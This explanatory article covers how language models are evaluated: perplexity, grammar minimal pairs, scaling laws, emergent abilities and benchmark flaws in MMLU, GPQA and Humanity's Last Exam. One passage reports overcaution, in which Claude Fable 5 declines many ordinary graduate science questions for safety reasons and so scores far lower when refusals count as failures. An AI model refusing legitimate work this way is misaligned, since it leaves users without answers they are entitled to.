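# How large language models are evaluated, and what the results can show

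## What a language model is and what an evaluation claims

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do programs that write software or search the web for a user. An evaluation gives a model a test and scores its responses. People cite the score as evidence for claims that range from the model having answered these particular questions to a company being able to trust it with the accounts, or the model understanding what it reads. How well the score supports a claim depends on exactly which system was tested and how far the claim goes beyond the test.

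### A probability for every text

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by giving a probability to each word that might follow. Equivalently, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences, which gives every possible text a number between 0 and 1, with larger numbers for likelier texts. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term in its work on speech recognition between 1975 and 1985, before it came to mean a chatbot in everyday speech.

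The chain rule of probability makes these two descriptions equivalent. For a sequence of words $w_1$ to $w_n$,

$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

The lecture notes *N-gram Language Models* (2026) apply the chain rule of probability to "the cat sat", multiplying the probability of "the" by that of "cat" after "the" and that of "sat" after "the cat". The rule holds for any sequence and requires no assumptions about language. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ ten-word sentences, so nobody could store a probability for each. With the chain rule, a program that can compute next-word probabilities after any beginning can calculate the probability of any sentence when it is needed.

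The same probabilities also produce text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of .44 to "all" and .33 to "the", with the rest split between "your" and "that". The program picks one of these words at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of .77. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore .44 × .77, or about .34. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a special marker that ends the response. This process is called sampling, and because of it one model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a word other than the most likely one.

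The quality of the text a model produces depends heavily on how much of the earlier text it can use. In an earlier draft of their book, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) print a sentence from a model trained on Jane Austen's writing that uses only the previous two words to choose the next. The sentence begins "'You are uniformly charming!' cried he, with a smile of associating", and the rest is just as unclear. Large models can use tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier words.

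Today's models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). "Large" refers to the amount of training text and to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the neural network that makes the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

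### Training, and what sits the test

The first stage of training is pretraining. The network predicts each token of existing text in turn, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. The resulting base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

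Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. Instruction tuning continues the token prediction on a collection of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment raises the probability of responses that people or another model preferred and lowers the probability of those they rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts math and other problems whose answers a program can check, and training favors whatever led to correct answers.

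Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define a language model more narrowly than the textbook does, as any system "trained only on the task of string prediction". They used this definition to argue that text alone cannot teach meaning, and it suited the models they were discussing, such as GPT-2. It still fits pretraining, but not the products people use now. Instruction tuning is arguably more string prediction on better-chosen strings, but a reward for a correct answer is a different kind of training signal. Many of the most powerful models also convert images, audio or video into tokens, and a product may connect its model to a search engine or a calculator. Such a system is still a language model in the probabilistic sense, because it outputs a distribution over next tokens at each step. But it isn't a language model in Bender and Koller's sense, so applying conclusions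 about systems trained only on strings to it requires further argument.

An evaluation tests a model together with its prompt, tools and computing budget. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends that evaluators treat this whole configuration as the thing they are measuring. Changing the tools or prompt can change scores substantially. GeneGPT, which connects the model Codex to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those lower scores came from several models, so the tools may not account for the entire gap. A cleaner comparison kept the model fixed and found that adding retrieved documents to GPT-4's prompt improved its accuracy on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, by 32.6 to 49.0%.

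Computing budget matters in the same way. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second network choose among them. The gain was about what they would have expected from a model 30 times larger. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing or further training. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, and its score depends in large part on which tools it is given.

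### The four parts of an evaluation

Most published scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, distinguishes between a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its worked example is GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021.

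The phenomenon is what the designers want to know about, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is what the model has to do, which is to answer word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. Human writers produced 8,500 of these problems, and Cobbe and colleagues set 1,000 aside for testing. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, or 6 each. The metric is the rule that turns responses into a score. GSM8K uses exact match on the final answer, so a response to this problem must end in 6 to earn the point, however good its working. The claim is what someone concludes from the score. Cobbe and colleagues offered the set as useful for "probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models", which is a broader ability than solving arithmetic word problems.

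Any of these parts can cause problems. The metric covers only the final number, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach it through flawed reasoning. The task requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to use a calculator because the models made so many arithmetic errors, so the published scores are for models with a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer that the benchmark itself do the calculating, so that differences in setup aren't mistaken for differences between models. The form of the answer also affects the score. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to write out its steps, but 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer at once. These are 2021 models, far behind current ones, but the problems and the network size were the same in both cases.

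Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability people take it to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts the view from educational testing that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same score can therefore be good evidence about one ability and weak evidence about another. For example, Bean and colleagues find GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school math, but less clearly valid when readers treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning".

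Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. A reliable measurement is not necessarily valid. For example, a program that compares final numbers will always give the same response the same grade, but it may reward the wrong thing every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent's score of 82% on a benchmark does not show that the agent has 82% of the capability the benchmark's designers intended to measure.

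Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. This happens easily because models train on text from the web, where many benchmarks are available, and the score then partly reflects recall. Saturation means that a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models, usually because they all score near the top.

### Five claims of rising strength

Suppose a model gets 900 of the 1,000 GSM8K test problems right. Someone could use that result to support any of the claims below, but each needs an assumption that the score doesn't establish.

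| Claim | Example | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It solved these items | It got 900 of these 1,000 problems right | The answer key is correct and the scoring program read the responses properly |
| It solves items of this kind | It would get about 90% of new grade-school word problems right | The test items fairly represent the kind, and the model had not met them in training |
| It has a general ability | It can reason mathematically in several steps | Success on these items depends on that ability and not on something narrower |
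| It will perform in real use | It will handle a small firm's invoices | The work, the configuration and the people around it resemble the test in the ways that matter |
| It understands | It understands what the problems are about | Some account of understanding is right, and performance like this is evidence of understanding on that account |

Even the weakest claim can be wrong if the test problems contain errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems in their dataset had errors serious enough to make them unusable. Even a 1% rate of such errors would make it hard to tell apart two models scoring 97% and 98%, though it would hardly matter for a model scoring 50%.

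Generalizing from a test's items to new items of the same kind is ordinary statistical inference. A particular group of writers produced the 1,000 problems under instructions to be diverse, so the problems are not a random sample of all grade-school word problems. If they were, a score of 90% would put the true rate between roughly 88 and 92%, with 95% confidence. That margin of error also does not account for contamination, which can raise the score on every familiar item at once.

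Inferring a general ability is harder, and more items of the same sort may not help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but an emerald first examined after that date would be green under one and blue under the other. Likewise, a model's correct answers on a legal test might show general legal reasoning. They might equally show skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. These explanations all predict the same test score, but they predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the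 current law for itself.

Real use adds new things to evaluate as well as new questions. Reynolds distinguishes a base model, an application that connects the model to a database, and a memo that a lawyer has checked. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal test questions correctly, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. If the application leaves out a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nobody is instructed to search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though both findings are true. The test didn't measure the application's search for cases, and the lawyers were checking for invented citations.

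This example is invented, but Reynolds has a similar real one. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements, on the grounds that the tools drew on trusted databases. A preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in 2025 found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools. The vendors had inferred the quality of the output from the quality of one component.

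An evaluation can support a claim about real use without first establishing general ability. A law firm, for example, can run a sample of its own requests through the application and the usual review, then count the defects in the final memos. The results would support using the tool for those requests even if nobody ever settles whether the underlying model can reason about law in general. Reynolds says this more direct evidence is often better, which seems right for a buyer with one job in mind.

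Understanding is different, because people disagree about what the word requires. Lin uses "functional understanding" to mean, roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and separates it from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. For Bender and Koller, understanding means working out what a speaker intends to communicate from the speaker's words. Good scores on many varied tasks are direct evidence for understanding in Lin's sense. They are evidence for understanding in Bender and Koller's sense only if the tasks require working out someone's intent, and a test of cookie arithmetic is not designed to show whether they do.

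## Scores for predicting text

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so the most direct test of a base model is to give it new text and measure how much probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. Nobody has to write questions or grade answers. Developers still mainly use this measure to track a training run.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a long text that product is too small to work with, so evaluators take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If a model gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next, that token costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Confident mistakes are expensive: a token that the model thought had a 1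 in 1,000 chance costs about 10 bits. Cross-entropy is the average cost over the $N$ tokens of the test text:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q(w_i \mid w_1 \cdots w_{i-1})$$

The general formula for cross-entropy compares two probability distributions. Pietsch (2026) explains in *Words as Difference Makers* that it simplifies here because the "true" distribution gives the token that occurred a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Training minimizes the same quantity, called the loss, usually with natural logarithms. A compression program that used the model's predictions could store the text in about $H$ bits per token, so better predictions would let it store the text in fewer bits.

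Perplexity is $2^H$. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their average, $H$, is 2 bits, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. The average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both $H$ and perplexity are better.

Neither measure allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. For example, one model might split a passage of 4,000 letters and spaces into 1,000 tokens and need 3 bits for each, while another splits it into 750 longer tokens and needs 4 bits for each. Both models need 3,000 bits for the passage, so they predict it equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second a perplexity of 16. Evaluators avoid this problem by dividing the total number of bits by the number of bytes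 needed to store the text. An ordinary English letter or space takes one byte, so both models score 0.75 bits per byte.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) makes a similar correction, comparing four models with different tokens by bits per character. One model tested on several collections needed considerably more bits per character for poems than for Wikipedia, so a score is hard to interpret unless the text is named. The text should also be new to the model, so the paper's tests included dated BBC news articles, some of which could not have been in the training data.

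### How well people predict English

Shannon (1951) tested how well people predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space. In one run, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. In another version, the subject kept guessing each character until it was right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

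Shannon then measured how much the earlier text helped a subject guess the next character. He used 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and ran a similar test with longer passages. With no earlier text, the best guess is a space, which is right about 18% of the time. The subject's first guess was right 51% of the time with four characters known and 80% of the time with 100 characters known.

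Shannon converted guesses into bits by first replacing each character with the number of guesses the subject needed. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the passage from those numbers, so they contain all its information. Most of them are 1, so they take few bits to store. Shannon calculated from their frequencies that English takes between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader knows the previous 100 characters, compared with 4.03 bits from letter frequencies alone. The range is rough because the samples were small and the lower figure assumes an ideal guesser. Scheibner and colleagues found that modern models given 100 characters also fall within it. The number of bits per character kept falling slowly as the models received more context, up to about 10,000 characters, so English has structure over much longer distances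 than Shannon could test.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token of web text. Their 18,530 guesses were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26 and 32%. Tokens are an odd unit for people, and the gap shrank considerably when the comparison covered only whole words. Even so, these models were better than people at predicting web text at a time when some people still beat them on a set of competition math problems, so skill at prediction did not guarantee skill at everything people write about.

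### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

An average over a whole text also doesn't show what specifically a model has learned. A narrower test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The comparison is necessary because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as its length or a rare word, and those reasons apply to both sentences in the pair.

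*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 such pairs, which were generated from templates written by linguists and cover 12 areas of English grammar. A model earns a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. Individual people agreed with the answer key on 88.6% of pairs. GPT-2, the best model tested, scored 81.5%, and a model that only counted sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%. Scoring well therefore takes more than knowing which words often appear next to each other.

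GPT-2 scored 89.0% on agreement between subjects and verbs, close to people's 90.9%. It did much worse on the rules limiting how English forms questions, which exclude sentences like "Which is John fixing bikes?", scoring 70.6% against people's 84.9%. Its accuracy on agreement also fell by 22 points when another noun came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake".

These scores are dated, but the problem of interpreting them remains. A high score shows that a model's probabilities follow a grammatical distinction in these sentences, but not that the model has learned the rule a linguist would state. In an example from Warstadt and colleagues, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical because "what" stands in for the object of "find", while "Brett knew that many waiters find" is missing an object. The models mostly detected an extra object in sentences with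 "what", but not a missing object in sentences with "that". A model that had learned how "what" relates to the missing object should have detected both errors.

The templates are another weakness. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's sentences for varying little in structure and having implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. That keeps the comparison within a pair fair, but it doesn't show that a model would do as well on the more varied sentences people write.

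### Scaling laws

Prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, whereas most test scores do not change smoothly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computing. Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times as many parameters would multiply the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and the next tenfold increase would do the same. Pietsch quotes their finding that the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude in computing and six in model size.

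A later version of the law combines model size $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs and use them to predict the loss of large ones. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its data grow. $E$ stays the same at any scale, because text is not fully predictable. For instance, nobody could be sure what a novelist will name the next character.

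Companies spent heavily on larger models partly because of these laws. But as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the laws describe prediction of text similar to the training data. Buyers want the models to do tasks, and a given task may depend on very few of the tokens over which loss is averaged. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 bits to 1. The probability given to the right answer rises from 1/32 to 1/2, a large improvement at arithmetic, but the average loss falls by only 0.004 bits per token, too little to notice on a chart.

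### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which task scores did not follow the smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. The finding mattered beyond these tests because, if abilities could appear without warning, dangerous ones might too.

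*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
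|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test with 100 questions would probably give the first model a score of zero, making it look as if it had no ability. Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress, because a model may raise the probability of the right option for a long time without scoring any points until that option becomes the most probable.

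Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept exact match but added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring.

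The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could hide gradual improvement, and had found that loss on six of the emergent tasks improved in small models whose scores had not changed. They called the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, such as MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation in the table treats errors as independent, which they are not in real answers. A smoother metric is also not necessarily better. A sum with one wrong digit earns partial credit but is of little use to someone who needs the right answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the token-counting measure barely distinguished easy questions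 from hard ones on a word-unscrambling task, and did not track exact-match success closely.

Later work found jumps that the metric cannot explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart during training, measuring both accuracy and the probability of the correct option. Both measures began to rise only after the loss had dropped below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' scores on addition fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous metric.

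Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point in training when an ability appears. They used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tested simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at a different point in each run, earlier on average in larger models, and never came in some small models. The models are tiny and the skills narrow, but the probability itself jumped, so the effect was not created by the choice of scoring rule. Such jumps are compatible with a smooth loss curve, since many small jumps at different times can add up to a gradual decline.

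The choice of metric therefore explains why many published curves looked so steep, and it was a good reason to distrust them. It doesn't explain why a probability stays flat and then rises, or when that will happen. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reaches a similar conclusion and leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in how the model works. The order in which models learn skills may be more regular than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills appeared in a fairly consistent order across several families of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

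### Predicting task scores from loss

Developers deciding whether to pay for a large training run need to know whether small runs can forecast its task scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and score on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training collections looked better.

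Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. They skipped loss altogether, arguing that predicting loss from computing and then scores from loss compounds the errors of both steps. Instead they fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to the amount of training computing $C$, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero:

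$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

As $C$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The curve fitted to smaller models was used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, while Lourie and colleagues showed how much results change when the recipe or the test setup does. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were noisy. That cutoff is reasonable, but it excludes the flat stretch that the emergence dispute was about. The method can forecast how far a score will climb once it has started to rise, but not when a task that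 every small model fails will become possible.

Other recent work tries to learn more from loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same mix of data and reaching the same loss have similar abilities, even when their size or design differs, although the relationship between loss and score varies greatly from task to task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens rather than from their average. This seems promising, since averaging hid the improvement at sums in the example above.

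### Base models and post-trained models

A long test text contains so many tokens that chance hardly affects a model's prediction score. A model that predicts one large sample of new text well will therefore very probably do as well on another from the same source. This makes loss a good way to compare base models trained on similar data, or to notice that a training run has gone wrong. Showing that a model can also do a particular task requires evidence about that task.

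The scores are much less informative about the post-trained models that people use. A base model that follows a request to explain the moon landing with another request may be predicting web text well, since lists of such requests appear online. Post-training makes that continuation less likely and an explanation more likely. The resulting chatbot could easily be better at what its users care about even if it is worse at predicting web pages. Reinforcement learning makes the scores less informative still, because it rewards any response that reaches the correct answer. The probability a model gives to one particular written solution therefore reveals little about whether it can solve the problem.

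Lupyan (2025) notes in *Large language models have learned to use language* that a base model's probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, yet base models appear unable to say which is which when asked. In preliminary tests, models seemed to gain the ability to explicitly separate grammar from meaning after further training on a small set of instructions and responses, none of which involved judging grammar. A base model could therefore score highly on a minimal-pair test before it could answer questions about grammar.

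## Question sets with known answers

Asking a model questions is a more direct way to find out whether it knows something. For years researchers compared models mainly by using questions whose answers had been written in advance, because a program can grade thousands of replies and anyone can repeat the test. The percentage of correct answers depends on how the program asks the questions and reads the replies, whether the answer key is right, and how many questions there are.

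### From question to score

One question in MMLU describes a 33-year-old man who bleeds during the removal of his thyroid gland and afterward has low blood calcium. The model must choose which damaged vessel explains the low calcium. The correct option in the answer key is C, a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, which is an artery at the base of the neck. That branch supplies blood to the parathyroid glands, which control calcium.

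An evaluator can grade this question without letting the model write anything. The program supplies the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:", then looks up the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token. Suppose A gets 0.10, B 0.22, C 0.41 and D 0.12, with the remaining 0.15 spread over other tokens. C has the highest probability, so the model earns the point. It would also earn the point if C had 0.03 and the other letters less, although it would then usually write something other than one of these letters if allowed to answer freely.

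Another method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the full text of each option. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so evaluators often divide the log-probability by the option's length. These details can affect a score more than the choice of model does. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and ran a popular leaderboard, compared three programs for scoring MMLU. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored about 64% with two programs that used only the answer letters and about 49% with one that used the probability of the whole answer.

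For chatbots, evaluators usually grade generated text. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with something like "The answer is (C)", and a program searches the reply for that pattern. This method is closer to how people use the model, and writing out the steps helps on many problems, as it did on GSM8K. But a reply that ends with the correct answer without its letter may score zero.

Evaluators must also decide how to handle refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines many science questions for safety reasons, and the testing company Vals AI initially passed those questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the two models together scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, but that the score was 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The lower score fairly reflects how often a user without the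 second model would get an answer, though it is a poor measure of what Fable 5 knows about science.

Base models need help with the answer format, so evaluators put solved example questions in the prompt before the real one. MMLU conventionally uses five examples from the same subject. The examples make a single letter a likely continuation, and may also hint at the kind of reasoning required, without changing the model's parameters. Post-trained models can usually follow an instruction about the format instead. Scores obtained with five examples are not directly comparable with scores obtained with none.

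With four options, blind guessing scores 25%. If $p$ is the raw score and $k$ the number of options, the usual correction is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Correcting for guessing on MMLU's four-option questions lowers GPT-3's score from 43.9% to about 25%, and would lower a score of 90% to about 87%. The correction formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options. A model that can always rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two will score about 50%, which the formula lowers to 33%, the same result as for a model that knows a third of the answers and nothing about the rest.

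### How the sets were replaced

Wang, Singh and colleagues released GLUE in 2018. Its nine tasks tested how well a model handles English sentences, for instance whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models beat the human score within about a year, so the group released a harder version, SuperGLUE, and models beat the human score on that too. Developers trained their models on examples of each task before testing them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed MMLU in 2020 to test what a model had learned in pretraining, with no training on the task.

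The most recent scores below come from two company pages, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Set | Contents | Best model at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | 9 tasks on English sentences | About 70 | Above the human score of 87.1 by mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | 8 harder language tasks | 71.5 | Above the human score of 89.8 by January 2021 |
| MMLU (2020) | 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects | 43.9% | About 88% by mid-2024, then above 90% |
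| GPQA Diamond (2023) | 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics | About 39% | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields | Below 9% | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra still include GPQA Diamond but no longer include MMLU. Some reports still include a multilingual version of MMLU. Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.67% on it across 14 languages other than English, according to *Section 6* of an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

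A high score on MMLU translated into Swedish is decent evidence that a model knows school subjects in Swedish, but weaker evidence that it knows about Sweden. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models' results on machine-translated MMLU questions with their results on tests originally written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. Where a local test covered ordinary school subjects, it ranked as many as 19 out of 20 pairs of models in the same order as translated MMLU did. For a test of facts about Swedish people and events, the share was only about three out of four. That was also the only test without multiple-choice options, so the format may explain part of the difference.

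GPQA's designers wanted questions that a web search wouldn't answer. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists human scores of about 65% for specialists in their own field and 34% for experts from other fields. It presents these as scores on the Diamond questions, but they come from a larger GPQA collection. The designers picked the Diamond questions largely because specialists had answered them correctly and most non-specialists had not, so specialists would be expected to score above 65% on them. GPT-6 Astra's 96% is very high by any human standard, but its lead over specialists is smaller than the 31-point difference between 96% and 65%.

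Humanity's Last Exam was a response to scores above 90% on MMLU, according to its makers' paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale AI, which created the test with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

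The makers of the test Humanity's Last Exam first put each submitted question to leading models and rejected those the models could answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an article about the test, lists launch scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for OpenAI's o1. These scores were low partly because of the filter, so they didn't show that the models would fail 92% or more of the questions a specialist might ask. The later rise in scores is stronger evidence of improvement, because newer models are answering questions chosen because earlier models failed them, although tools now help the newer models.

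The setup also matters when comparing current models on this test. Anthropic reports that its earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.6% with tools, and OpenAI's table lists 65.0% for the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluation company, measured 59.1%, which is 6.5 points below Anthropic's figure. Anthropic reports a smaller gap, 2.1 points, between Fable 5.1 and its Opus 5.5, which scored 67.7%.

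### Wrong keys and fragile formats

Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of the whole set contained an error. Virology was worst, with errors in 57% of the questions they checked. A third had a wrong answer in the key, and others were unclear or had more than one right answer. As with GSM8K, such errors make small gaps between the top models hard to interpret. A score well above what the errors should allow would suggest that the model had been trained on the answer key.

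Errors are a bigger problem for Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions were likely wrong. The exam was made hard by filtering out questions that models answered correctly, which probably raised the error rate. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95. It also keeps nearly all 50 faulty questions, because the models' correct answers don't match the wrong keys. About a third of the remaining questions are then faulty, compared with 5% of those submitted. Two rounds of expert review followed the filter, but reviewers at that stage face a much higher error rate than the original submissions had. The exam's makers partly confirmed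 FutureHouse's findings, and in September 2026 they released a refined subset of 1,000 questions.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to determine why models lost points on six physics benchmarks. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong on 98 questions. The physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. In a separate run, the model's average score over four attempts was 47.3% on the original 202 questions and 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the researchers removed the flawed ones.

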